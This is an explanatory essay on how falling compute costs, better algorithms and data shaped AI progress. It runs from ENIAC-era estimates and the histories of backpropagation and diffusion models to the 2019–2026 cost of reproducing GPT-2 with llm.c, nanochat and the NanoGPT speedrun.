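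With that corrected, the amount of compute a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 5.6 years between 1946 and 2012, close to Schmidhuber's five. Robert Mercer of the IBM group recalled that the price of computing fell 35% to 40% a year from the late 1960s until 2013, a tenfold fall every 4.5 to 5.3 years. The MIT figures give 6.8 years per tenfold fall for 2012 to 2026.

Even 6.8 years is a low estimate of how long a tenfold fall takes. An H100 at 1.50 dollars an hour was near the bottom of the range that renters were paying in late 2025. At the transaction price of 2.74 dollars that EconoTimes reported for mid-October 2026, the job costs 192 million dollars, the fall since Titan shrinks to about 62-fold and the tenfold time grows to 7.8 years. The comparison also mixes precisions, since Titan's speed is for 64-bit numbers and the H100's is for 16-bit ones. Titan could do 32-bit arithmetic,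 which is what people used for neural networks in 2012, about three times as fast. Counting that, the fall is about 40-fold at the MIT price of 1.50 dollars and 20-fold at the October price. However, rent includes the owner's profit and the Titan figure doesn't, which makes the fall look smaller than it was.

The assumed speed for ENIAC, 500 operations a second, is reasonable. The machine did about 350 multiplications or 5,000 additions a second, so an even mixture would run at around 650 operations a second. But ENIAC could hold only twenty ten-digit whole numbers, while a large language model has billions of weights, and the calculation leaves out the cost of storing them.

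The 10^26 figure is also a guess. In a note quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below that size and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. A different size would change all three bills in proportion, so their ratios would stay the same.

### Cheaper hardware or more money

Training compute is the money spent on a run multiplied by the FLOP a dollar buys, so its growth comes from growth in spending and in FLOP per dollar. MIT FutureTech separates the two by comparing the fall in cost with the growth of what it calls investment, which grew 1.5-fold a year up to 2012 and has grown 4.3-fold a year since.

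Those two rates look like growth in training compute, not in spending. The 20-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found before 2010 is equivalent to 1.5-fold growth a year, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since then. If spending had grown 4.3-fold a year for 14 years to reach 105 million dollars, a leading run in 2012 would have cost 14 cents, less than the several dollars' worth of electricity that AlexNet's two gaming cards used.

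If the rates describe compute, the split comes out like this.

| Period | Growth in training compute | From cheaper hardware | From greater spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2012 | 420 billion times | 720 billion times | 0.6 times |
| 2012–2026, H100 at $1.50 | 740 million times | 114 times | 6.5 million times |
| 2012–2026, H100 at $2.74 | 740 million times | 62 times | 12 million times |

Before 2012, the compute in researchers' runs grew about as fast as hardware got cheaper, so the money spent per run stayed flat or fell slightly. This matches Moravec's account of laboratories using hardware gains to buy cheaper machines. MIT FutureTech says that hardware outgrew investment by almost 2,000 times in this period. Correcting the trillion figure reduces that ratio to 1.7, and if the rates describe compute, the ratio doesn't compare hardware with investment.

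After 2012, compute grew by almost nine powers of ten. Hardware accounted for about two of these and higher spending for nearly seven. As a rough check, AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP would have cost 56 dollars at Titan's rate. The increase from 56 dollars to 105 million dollars is a factor of 1.9 million, or 2.8-fold a year, which is within the two- to threefold annual growth that Epoch AI found in the cost of training frontier models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that since 2018 the extra compute has probably come mainly from putting more chips in each cluster.

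Someone with 1,000 dollars for a single run benefits only from the gains in the hardware column. At the pace since 2012, a 10^26 FLOP run would fit that budget after 34 years. At October's rental price and the slower rate that goes with it, that would take 41 years.

### Was hardware really the limit?

MIT FutureTech concludes that hardware efficiency limited AI for 70 years, more than ideas, data or money did. It argues that ideas weren't the main limit because the important ones came early. Shannon described next-word prediction in 1948, Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, in 1957, and several people found versions of backpropagation before it caught on in the 1980s.

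The evidence for this view from the time is a 1990 review by two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote that most people simulated neural networks on serial computers and that "speed limitations keep such networks relatively small". This is decent evidence that researchers felt short of compute, but weak evidence that they lacked nothing else. Widrow and Lehr were describing networks in general, and they did not claim in the quoted passage that larger ones would have learned language. Elman's 1990 network ran in under an hour, and he could easily have run a larger one.

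Brown and colleagues are a better source because they had revived an old idea and knew what had held it back. They blamed the limits of both computers and available text. Sharman (1990), looking back at Weaver's proposal, gave the same two reasons. MIT FutureTech concedes much of this, saying that large text collections depended on the internet and cheap personal computers, and so were themselves products of better hardware. Its calculations leave out the cost of producing the text.

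GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text are about 225 billion words. A typist working full time at 60 words a minute copies about 7 million words a year, so copying the text would take some 31,000 typist-years and cost a little over a billion dollars at 40,000 dollars a year. The libraries of 1948 held enough books to copy. Doing GPT-3's training arithmetic on ENIAC would have cost almost 3 × 10^19 dollars, about 20 billion times as much. A determined government could have bought the text, but no government could have bought the compute, so the MIT conclusion holds for Shannon's time by a wide margin.

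The price of compute doesn't explain why nobody trained GPT-style models in 2012. At Titan's rate, GPT-1's training compute would have cost about 2,000 dollars, GPT-2's about 230,000 and GPT-3's about 37 million. Large companies could have paid for any of the three, and the web already had plenty of text. Splitting the bigger models across the small memories of 2012 GPUs would have been difficult, but the more basic obstacle was that nobody knew how to build them. Attention for translation came in 2014 and the Transformer in 2017. Nobody had yet shown that a next-word predictor would keep improving as it grew. That evidence later persuaded companies to pay for larger models.

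Epoch AI estimates that better methods for language models have had the same effect as doubling compute every 5 to 14 months. Even at the slowest of these rates, the gain from 2012 to 2026 would be about 4,000-fold, many times the gain from cheaper hardware over the same years. Without those methods, the $12 billion run on Titan would have produced a model far worse than today's frontier models.

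MIT FutureTech replies that with more compute, people would have found the missing ideas sooner, because they could have run more experiments and seen which directions worked. That is plausible, since Bengio's training run took three weeks on 40 processors and a team can't try many designs at that pace. But the claim can't be tested, and a lack of compute isn't always what delays ideas. The hostility to statistics that the IBM group met went back to at least 1957, when the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked statistical accounts of language. By the late 1960s a supercomputer such as the CDC 6600, with 256,000 words of memory, could have held Shannon's table of letter triples ten times over, but hardly anyone was interested in filling in the table.

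## Backpropagation and diffusion models

No budget in 1948 could have paid for the arithmetic used to train GPT-3. Backpropagation and diffusion models, a kind of image generator, also took years to succeed, but in both cases researchers could have afforded the decisive experiment long before anyone ran it. Backpropagation was first published in 1970, and the paper that made it famous appeared 16 years later. Diffusion models took five years, from 2015 to 2020.

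### Three discoveries of backpropagation

Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, wanted to know how much the small rounding error at each step of a long calculation changes the final answer. The effect depends on the slope of the answer with respect to each intermediate result, and he could get all the slopes in a single pass by working backwards from the end. According to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis included FORTRAN code but did not mention neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish, and the essay *backstory of backpropagation* reports that hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s.

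Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out the same method for neural networks in about 1971. His thesis committee doubted it would work and told him to find a patron. He tried Marvin Minsky, the best-known AI researcher at MIT, who replied that everybody knew a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a method that needed smooth outputs would convince nobody. When Werbos wrote the idea up more simply, the committee found it too trivial for a doctorate. He got his degree in 1974 by using the method to fit a political scientist's model of nationalism. A 1978 paper mentioned the technique, but the appendix explaining it was cut to meet a page limit. He published its use for neural networks in 1982.

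That same year David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, discovered backpropagation independently. He and his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, later a co-author of the AlexNet paper, largely dropped it because it needed over 1,000 steps to learn anything and Hinton expected it to get stuck in local minima. These are settings of the weights that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist. Hinton spent more than a year on Boltzmann machines, networks of units that switch on and off at random. When those disappointed him, he asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation. They all refused, so he wrote it himself in a weekend.

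### What the 1986 experiments cost

In the larger of the two main experiments in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. It received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to name the relative. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, it got the other four right. The inputs didn't describe the people, yet one unit in the network's second layer learned to separate English from Italian, another to encode a person's generation, and another to encode the branch of the family.

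The network had 24 inputs for people and 12 for relationships, then layers of 12, 12 and 6 units, and 24 outputs. Each group of inputs fed its own half of the first of those layers. That makes 576 weights, plus one adjustable constant for each of the 54 units, or 630 numbers to learn. Training took 1,500 passes through the 100 facts. At about six FLOP per number for each fact,

1,500 × 100 × 630 × 6 ≈ 6 × 10^8 FLOP

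In the other experiment, a network with 17 parameters learned to recognise whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible input patterns, or roughly 10^7 FLOP.

A PDP-10, the million-dollar mainframe that many AI laboratories used in the 1970s, did about 100,000 FLOP/s. It would have learned the family trees in about 95 minutes, or two hours counting the time to compute the S-shaped functions. The symmetry task would have taken two or three minutes. Spreading the machine's price over five years gives about 23 dollars an hour, so the family trees experiment would have cost less than 50 dollars. The machine also had enough memory, since the program had to store only about 1,900 numbers for the weights and their updates.

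Even a hundred failed attempts would have taken at most nine days of machine time. Hinton's generation did not have much faster computers either, as Moravec's record of laboratory machines shows.

Schmidhuber writes that compute became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, which is what his rule gives for 15 years. The growth rates that Nordhaus measured give a factor of about 260. Both gains are large, but neither matters much for an experiment that was already cheap in 1970.

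In an interview for a 1991 thesis, Minsky said that computers in 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive" for backpropagation, which typically needed 100,000 repetitions. His count was about right, because the family-tree network processed 150,000 examples, but a network that small can do that in an afternoon.

### Why it took sixteen years

Researchers found the method in several fields, without reading each other's work. In control engineering, Henry Kelley had a forerunner by 1960, which passed slopes backwards from each stage of a process to the one before. Linnainmaa wrote for numerical analysts and Werbos for political scientists. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) credits Speelpenning with the first program to apply the method automatically to ordinary code, in 1980. It adds that machine learning researchers reinvented the method several times before Rumelhart's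 group made it popular.

Neural networks had also gone out of fashion. Hinton, in *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, blames a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert. They proved that simple perceptrons couldn't do some easy tasks, and strongly implied that more layers or better learning rules wouldn't help. Schmidhuber objects that research continued outside the English-speaking world. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Ukraine, published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, and in 1967 Shun-ichi Amari, in Japan, proposed training all the layers together by gradient descent. Amari and a student trained a five-layer network with two trainable layers. If Schmidhuber is right, the computers are even harder to blame, since researchers were already training hidden layers on the machines of the 1960s.

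The on-off neuron is the one obstacle that might have come from hardware. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. LeCun attributes its use to the cost of multiplication, but *backstory of backpropagation* gives evidence against this. Rosenblatt's 1962 book already covered perceptrons with continuous outputs. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single layer by gradient descent in the early 1960s, then spent years trying to train two layers of on-off neurons. Widrow later said that they "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, and that nobody at the time knew smooth units were the answer.

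Rumelhart and colleagues found in small experiments that networks got badly stuck in local minima only when they had barely enough connections for the task, and that adding a few more solved the problem. So researchers may not have needed cheaper compute, and the extra experiments it would have allowed, to see that local minima rarely mattered.

The remaining explanation is that no one had demonstrated backpropagation on something people cared about. Werbos had shown that the method could fit a political model. Hinton told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that a referee of the 1986 paper, a psychologist, was excited that a network had learned its own representation of words. That result was new, and it could have been done on a PDP-10.

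### What Hinton thinks went wrong in the 1980s

Despite its fame, backpropagation was not a practical success. Hinton told Ford that its supporters had probably oversold it, and that it turned out to be "just pretty good". In the early 1990s the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap between them, was better at recognizing handwritten digits and needed less fiddling, so most machine-learning researchers moved on from backpropagation.

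Hinton later decided that everyone had misunderstood the failure. His slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, give four real reasons for it. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had initialised the weights "in a stupid way" and used the wrong non-linear function. A lecture from his 2012 online course, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, gives smaller figures, with computers thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. A speaker on Web of Stories, recalling the early days of Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine, also thought the company's computers were thousands of times too slow for neural networks.

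These are round numbers from memory, but we can check them against the convolutional networks. AlexNet used nearly eight million times as much compute as the 1989 digit network and about 180 times as many images, so the slides' figure is closer for compute and the lecture's is closer for data.

The other two faults had nothing to do with hardware. Rumelhart and colleagues drew the starting weights of their symmetry network at random between −0.3 and 0.3. With weights in that range and layers of 12 units using the S-shaped logistic function, an error signal keeps at most about 15% of its size each time it passes back through a layer. After seven layers, at most about two millionths of it remain, so the early layers barely learn.

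Starting weights between −2 and 2 would keep the signal steady if every unit stayed on the steep part of its S-curve. In practice, weights that large push many units onto the flat parts. The ReLU largely avoids this problem, so better starting weights and the ReLU work best together, and neither requires a faster computer.

Hinton's group initially trained each layer without labels before applying backpropagation. In 2009 this cut the error rate on a standard speech test from the previous best of 24.4% to 23.0%. Hinton now says in his slides that the extra stage isn't necessary for training to work, though it helps a lot when labelled data are scarce.

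### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual destruction of an image. Training starts with a real picture and mixes in a little random noise, over and over, usually in 1,000 steps, until nothing but noise remains. The program doesn't have to go through the steps one at a time, because a formula gives the result at any step t directly:

x_t = √(a_t) × x_0 + √(1 − a_t) × ε

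Here x_0 is the original picture, ε is random noise of the same size, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. In the usual 2020 version, halfway through the steps, each pixel is 0.28 times its original value plus 0.96 times the noise. At the last step, the original contributes less than 1%.

The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise ε. The loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that the program added. Because the program generated the noise, the correct answer is always available and nobody has to label anything.

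To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes a small part of it, adds back a little fresh noise and repeats until it reaches step 0. The steps have to be small because if the network went from pure noise to a finished picture at once, its best guess would be a blurry average of all the training pictures. Over many steps, it can settle the rough layout early and the details later.

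### From 2015 to 2020

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley introduced the method in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They borrowed it from physics, where diffusion spreads a drop of ink through water. Schmidhuber traces it further back, to Christopher Jarzynski's work in the 1990s. The 2015 model's samples were recognisable as images but blurry, and few researchers pursued the method. Many preferred generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. GANs produced sharper images and needed only one pass per image instead of 1,000.

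Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley revived diffusion in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Both teams tested on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so training data can't explain the difference in their results on this test.

| | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2015 | Ho and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
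| Network | Convolutions at several scales | U-Net with attention, 36 million weights |
| Network predicts | The average and spread of the slightly cleaner picture | The noise |
| Loss | A bound on the probability of the real pictures | Squared error in the noise, with all steps equal |
| Bits per colour value (lower is better) | 5.40 or less | 3.75 or less |
| FID (lower is better) | None, as the measure dates from 2017 | 3.17 |

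A U-Net shrinks the image through a series of layers and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, using features extracted by another network. A score of 3.17 was better than most GANs achieved at the time.

Ho's team also tested the effect of the training objective alone, using the same network. The original objective is a sum over all the steps, and it gives by far the most weight to steps with hardly any noise. With Ho's settings, an error at step 2 counts about 50 times as much as an equal error at step 500, so training mostly reduces errors in noise too faint to see. The noise-predicting network scored an FID of 13.5 with this objective. When the team weighted every step equally, the FID fell to 3.17, while the bits per colour value got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75. The new weighting required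 a small change to the program and no extra compute.

The whole run took 10.6 hours on a rented Google machine that the team compared to eight V100 GPUs. At about 8 dollars an hour, it cost about 85 dollars. The same run would have cost about 850 dollars in 2015 by Schmidhuber's rule, or about 350 dollars at the rate Epoch AI measured across 470 GPUs.

Training processed about 100 million images at roughly six billion multiply-adds each, or about 4 × 10^18 FLOP in total, eight times the compute used to train AlexNet. A Titan X, a $1,000 gaming card from 2015, would have needed about three weeks at a third of its peak speed, and four of them would have needed five days. In 2014, an Oxford team had already spent two to three weeks training VGG, an image-recognition network, on four slightly slower cards.

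Training on larger pictures took longer. Ho's model of bedrooms, at 256 by 256 pixels, trained for nearly 13 days on the same kind of machine and would have taken about five months on four Titan X cards. Diffusion reached the public in 2022 through Stable Diffusion, which took 150,000 A100 hours to train. It uses latent diffusion, which compresses each picture with a separate network, then adds and removes noise in the compressed version, which has about 48 times fewer numbers. Even with the compression, no university group could have paid for that training run in 2015.

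The best argument that hardware delayed diffusion models is that Ho's network used parts that other people had found through their own expensive experiments. The U-Net dates from 2015 and the Transformer's attention from 2017. Ho's comparison of objectives kept the network fixed, so it doesn't show how a network from early 2015 would have done with the new loss. The theory was older than both parts. Pascal Vincent showed in 2011 that learning to remove noise amounts to learning which changes make a picture more probable, and Yang Song and Stefano Ermon used this idea to generate images in 2019.

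### Modern methods on old machines

Hobbyists have tested what old computers could have done. XORTRAN, a small neural network written in the version of FORTRAN used in 1965, learns the XOR function by backpropagation. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and a single-layer perceptron famously can't compute it. Feedbagel's *XORTRAN* quotes the developer's estimate that training would take about 30 minutes on an IBM 1130, a small computer from 1965. He couldn't measure the time because the only 1130 he had access to wasn't fully working.

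The same developer also trained a Transformer on a PDP-11, a minicomputer that the discussion thread *Paper Tape Is All You Need* dates to 1976. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) covers both projects. The Transformer has one layer and 1,216 weights, fits in 32 kilobytes of memory and learns to reverse a row of eight digits. daily.dev reports that training took 350 steps and 5.5 minutes. Training on a faster PDP-11 from 1979 took about 3.5 minutes and reached 100% accuracy.

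To get there, the developer replaced fractional numbers with whole-number arithmetic, looked up exponentials in a table and tuned the step size for each layer by hand. He first tested the design in a modern programming framework, so the 5.5 minutes don't include the search for a version that worked. Reversing eight digits is trivial for an ordinary program. The translation Transformer of 2017 had 175,000 times as many weights, and nobody in 1976 had a reason to believe that a larger version of the small model could translate.

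Other hobby projects are more limited. Feedbagel's *Transformer Neural Network Implemented in HyperTalk for Classic Macintosh* describes a Transformer of the same size written in a 1987 scripting language for stacks of electronic cards. Feedbagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters* describes someone else's Transformer, which has 25,000 weights and takes about a minute per token on a Commodore 64 home computer.

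A more useful experiment limits the compute budget. Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland gave themselves one day on a single Nvidia 2080 Ti to match BERT, Google's 2018 language model for tasks such as classifying text. The card also came out in 2018. *24 Hours on an Old Consumer GPU* puts their compute at about 1/136 of BERT's. They looked for changes that let the network process text faster, so it could learn from more text in the day. They came close to BERT's scores on a standard set of language tests. Someone with one gaming card could have done this in 2018 if they had known which changes to make.

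### When a delay points to hardware

These cases suggest that a delay is evidence of a hardware limit only if the later success used compute that researchers could not have obtained at the earlier date. The table applies this test to the successful runs, assuming 100,000 FLOP/s for the PDP-10 and 2 trillion FLOP/s for each Titan X.

| Later success | Training compute | Earlier machine | Time on that machine |
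|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees, 1986 | 6 × 10^8 FLOP | PDP-10, 1970 | 2 hours |
| Digit network, 1989 | 6 × 10^10 FLOP | PDP-10, 1970 | 1 week |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 FLOP | PDP-10, 1970 | 150,000 years |
| Diffusion, small photographs, 2020 | 4 × 10^18 FLOP | 4 Titan X cards, 2015 | 5 days |
| Diffusion, bedrooms, 2020 | 10^20 FLOP | 4 Titan X cards, 2015 | 5 months |

By this test, hardware explains much of the 26-year gap between the 1986 paper and AlexNet, though AlexNet also needed ImageNet. Hardware doesn't explain the 16 years before the 1986 paper.

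The rule overstates what early machines could do if it counts only the run that worked. Suppose finding the right design takes 100 attempts. The family-tree network would still have been affordable in 1970. The digit network would have needed two years on a million-dollar computer. No laboratory would have given it that much time, so hardware was a real barrier even though a single run was affordable. For small diffusion models, 100 attempts would take 18 months on one machine with four cards, or eight weeks on ten such machines. A well-equipped university group could have managed that in 2015, but a student with one gaming card could not.

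## Reproducing GPT-2 on a personal budget, 2019 to 2026

Since OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, people have trained models to the same standard several times and published the cost each time, which gives a direct measurement of falling costs. The cost fell from about $43,000 to about $40 in seven years, roughly a thousandfold drop, while Schmidhuber's rule predicts a 25-fold drop. Cheaper chips account for only a factor of about six.

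### What GPT-2 cost in 2019

GPT-2 is a Transformer that OpenAI made in several sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. The largest writes passable paragraphs but contains little knowledge by present standards. Andrej Karpathy, who has reproduced it twice, compares talking to a model of this class with talking to a kindergartener.

The usual estimate of GPT-2's training cost is second-hand. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) takes it from a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. By this account, OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. At peak speed, those devices could have done 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 23% of that maximum. That is a believable share for 2019, so the two estimates are at least consistent.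 The $43,000 covers one successful run and excludes salaries, failed attempts and the smaller models.

### llm.c and nanochat

Karpathy's first reproduction, in 2024, used llm.c, a training program of about 4,000 lines in C and its GPU dialect, CUDA. He started with the 124-million-weight version. According to Willison (2024), training it on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, took 90 minutes and 20 dollars on eight A100s. The full-sized model took 24 hours on a machine with eight H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* prices the machine at 28 dollars an hour. Others quote 576 dollars for the same run, which works out to 24 dollars an hour. The model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage.

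Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, covers every step from raw text to a working chatbot. Simon Willison reported at the time that four hours of training on eight H100s, which cost about $100, produced a model that could hold a conversation, and that 12 hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2.

Karpathy then set up a leaderboard for the time needed to beat GPT-2 on CORE, a score that averages 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. The network doesn't have to resemble GPT-2, so "reproducing" here means only reaching the same score. The table uses the leaderboard on the *nanochat* project page, plus two later results.

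| Date | Time on eight H100s | Main change | Cost at $24 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 12 hours | First release | $290 |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | Muon and other methods from the speedrun | $73 |
| 2 February 2026 | 2.91 hours | Some arithmetic on 8-bit numbers | $70 |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 hours | More text in each batch | $66 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | New training text, Nvidia's ClimbMix | $48 |
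| March 2026 | 1.80 hours | About 20 changes found by an AI agent | $43 |
| Later in 2026 | 1.65 hours | Not given | $40 |

The 1.80-hour result comes from Blockchain News, which reports Karpathy's account of an AI agent that made about 700 edits to the code, tested them on a 12-layer model, and kept those that lowered the loss. The improvements carried over to a 24-layer model. The 1.65-hour result, with a CORE score of 0.2626, comes from *Nanochat*, programmerraja's guide to the code.

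Karpathy assumed a price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, but rents have since changed. At the H100 prices that EconoTimes gave for October 2026, the 1.65-hour run costs 36 to 47 dollars. The project page also gives a price of about 15 dollars on a spot instance, but that implies renting H100s for under a dollar an hour each, well below the rents reported during the 2026 shortage. A single H100 can train practically the same model in about 13 hours, eight times as long.

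### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many of nanochat's methods came from a public contest run by the programmer Keller Jordan. Contestants race to train a model of about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100s. They stop when the model's loss on web text it hasn't seen falls to 3.28 nats per token (a perplexity of about 27) or lower.

According to a copy of the contest's page in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants may change nearly everything except the training and test text. They must run their program enough times to show, at the 1% significance level, that its average loss meets the target.

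The record for reproducing GPT-2 started at 45 minutes in May 2024, because llm.c's 90-minute run takes half as long on H100s. By January 2025 it was under three minutes, mostly because the model could learn as much from 0.73 billion tokens as it previously had from 10 billion. Five of the twenty improvements made in those eight months accounted for most of the speedup.

| Change | Before | After | Speedup |
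|---|---|---|---|
| Better step sizes, and rotary embeddings, which mark a token's position by rotating its keys and queries | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43 times |
| Muon, a new form of gradient descent | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26 times |
| Squared ReLU, keys and queries scaled to a fixed length, better starting weights | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47 times |
| Shortcuts from the input to later layers, and a limit on extreme scores | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 1.32 times |
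| FlexAttention, a tool for limiting which earlier tokens each token can look at | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43 times |

Together these five made training five times faster, and the other fifteen made it about three times faster.

Muon has spread the furthest of these changes. Ordinary updates to a grid of weights tend to be strong in a few directions and very weak in the rest. Muon rescales each update to roughly equal strength in all directions. The exact calculation would be too slow, so Jordan and his colleagues approximate it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast. By their figures, Muon needs about a third less text than the usual method and adds under 2% to the running time. Companies have since used it for large commercial models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

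The record time fell fifteenfold in the first eight months, but only by half in the next fourteen. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes. In June an automated research system from the company Recursive cut it from 79.7 to about 77 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives 77.5 seconds, and a post by Wang (2026) gives 77.34. This is about 35 times faster than the starting time, and renting the machine for that long costs about 50 cents.

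Some of the speedrun's tricks work only on small models. Jordan says this of methods that impose extra structure on the network, such as the limit on extreme scores. In October 2024 he tested whether the gains carry over to larger models by using that month's program to train a 1.5-billion-weight model. Matching GPT-2 on HellaSwag cost 233 dollars, while llm.c cost 576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same program was about 3.5 times faster than llm.c, so much of the gain carried over to the larger one.

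### Chips, software and methods

The cost of a training run depends on how much arithmetic the method needs, how much peak arithmetic a dollar rents, and how much of the peak the program achieves:

cost = FLOP needed ÷ (peak FLOP per dollar × share of peak achieved)

The January 2026 nanochat run is the best one to compare with GPT-2, because the project's documentation on Mintlify gives its training compute.

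| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed | 1.9 × 10^21 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 44 times |
| Peak FLOP per dollar of rent | 1.9 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 6.3 times |
| Share of peak achieved | 23% | 50% | 2.1 times |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590 times |

The gain from chips was therefore about a quarter of the 25-fold gain that Schmidhuber's rule predicts for seven years. Correcting for inflation raises it to about eightfold, or tenfold every 7.7 years, close to the rate Epoch AI found across its 470 GPUs. Even this may be slightly too high, because the 2019 price is Google's list price and the 2026 price comes from smaller clouds that tend to charge less.

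Hans Gundlach, who studies algorithmic progress, attributes a larger factor to chips in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. He splits the fall in training cost from GPT-2 to llm.c into about 10 times from cheaper chips, 3 times from needing fewer FLOP and a little over 2 times from everything else. But he uses a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, which counts its feature for skipping zeros. Without that feature the chip does 989 trillion, which cuts his factor of 10 to between 5 and 6 and raises the factor for everything else to about 4. By Schmidhuber's rule, chips should have given a factor of 10 over those five years.

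The split between the other two rows is uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes GPT-2 made over its training text. If it processed 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy and Gundlach assume, training took about 9 × 10^20 FLOP and the program reached only 11% of the chips' peak speed. The saving in FLOP would then be about 21-fold and the gain in achieved speed 4.5-fold. Their product is 94 whatever the token count, because it depends only on the bill, the hours and the chips.

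Gains in achieved speed can't go on for long, since no program can exceed 100% of the hardware's peak speed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this point about software tuning in general. A program running at 50% of the peak can become at most twice as fast this way. The speedrun began from a well-tuned program, and Gundlach found that improvements other than reducing FLOP made training only 1.1 times faster in total.

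The effect of data is harder to separate from that of method. GPT-2 trained on the same text many times, while the llm.c model trained on fewer than 30 billion tokens, mostly once. Gundlach thinks OpenAI could have saved much of the difference by collecting more text of the same quality. Better text also helps, and switching to ClimbMix cut nanochat's training time by more than a quarter. But such text may resemble the tests more closely, in which case the new model would match GPT-2 on CORE but do worse than GPT-2 on other tests.

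Someone with 1,000 dollars in 2019 had to wait five years to reproduce GPT-2. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the wait would have been eight years, until 2027. At the rate compute rents actually fell, with no improvement in methods, it would have been about 14 years.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Hernandez and Brown (2020), the source of the 16-month halving time cited at the start, found that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law gave a factor of 11 over the same years. Nanochat likewise took 44 times fewer FLOP than GPT-2, seven years later. The exact match is a coincidence, but the two results are broadly consistent.

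| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 44 times |
| Gundlach, fixed text and model size | GPT-2 class, 2019–2026 | 1.6 times | About 30 times |
| Gundlach, with better use of text | GPT-2 class, 2019–2026 | 2.2 times | About 300 times |
| nanochat against GPT-2 | FLOP only | 1.7 times | 44 times |
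| nanochat against GPT-2 | FLOP and achieved speed | 1.9 times | 94 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models | 2.8 times | 1,350 times |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Language models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 280,000 times |

Ho's figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which relies on published results for many models. Epoch AI's later range is wide enough to include no progress at all, so it mainly shows how uncertain the rate is and is of little use for planning.

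Model size explains some of the spread. Gundlach and his colleagues reran methods from 2012 to 2023 and found that the largest compute savings came from a few innovations whose benefit grows with compute. For small models, at around 10^18 FLOP, methods improved by a factor of 155 in total, or 1.58 per year. If this is right, people training small models gain less from better methods than large laboratories do. GPT-2 also came after the Transformer, so the record of its reproductions leaves out one of the biggest improvements of the period.

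Estimates of the full gain from the 2019 GPT-2 to the speedrun can differ widely, even when researchers look at the same records. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that Parker Whitfill puts the speedup on fixed hardware at 707 times, including better use of the chips, whereas Gundlach puts the fall in cost at about 75 times. Both find that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

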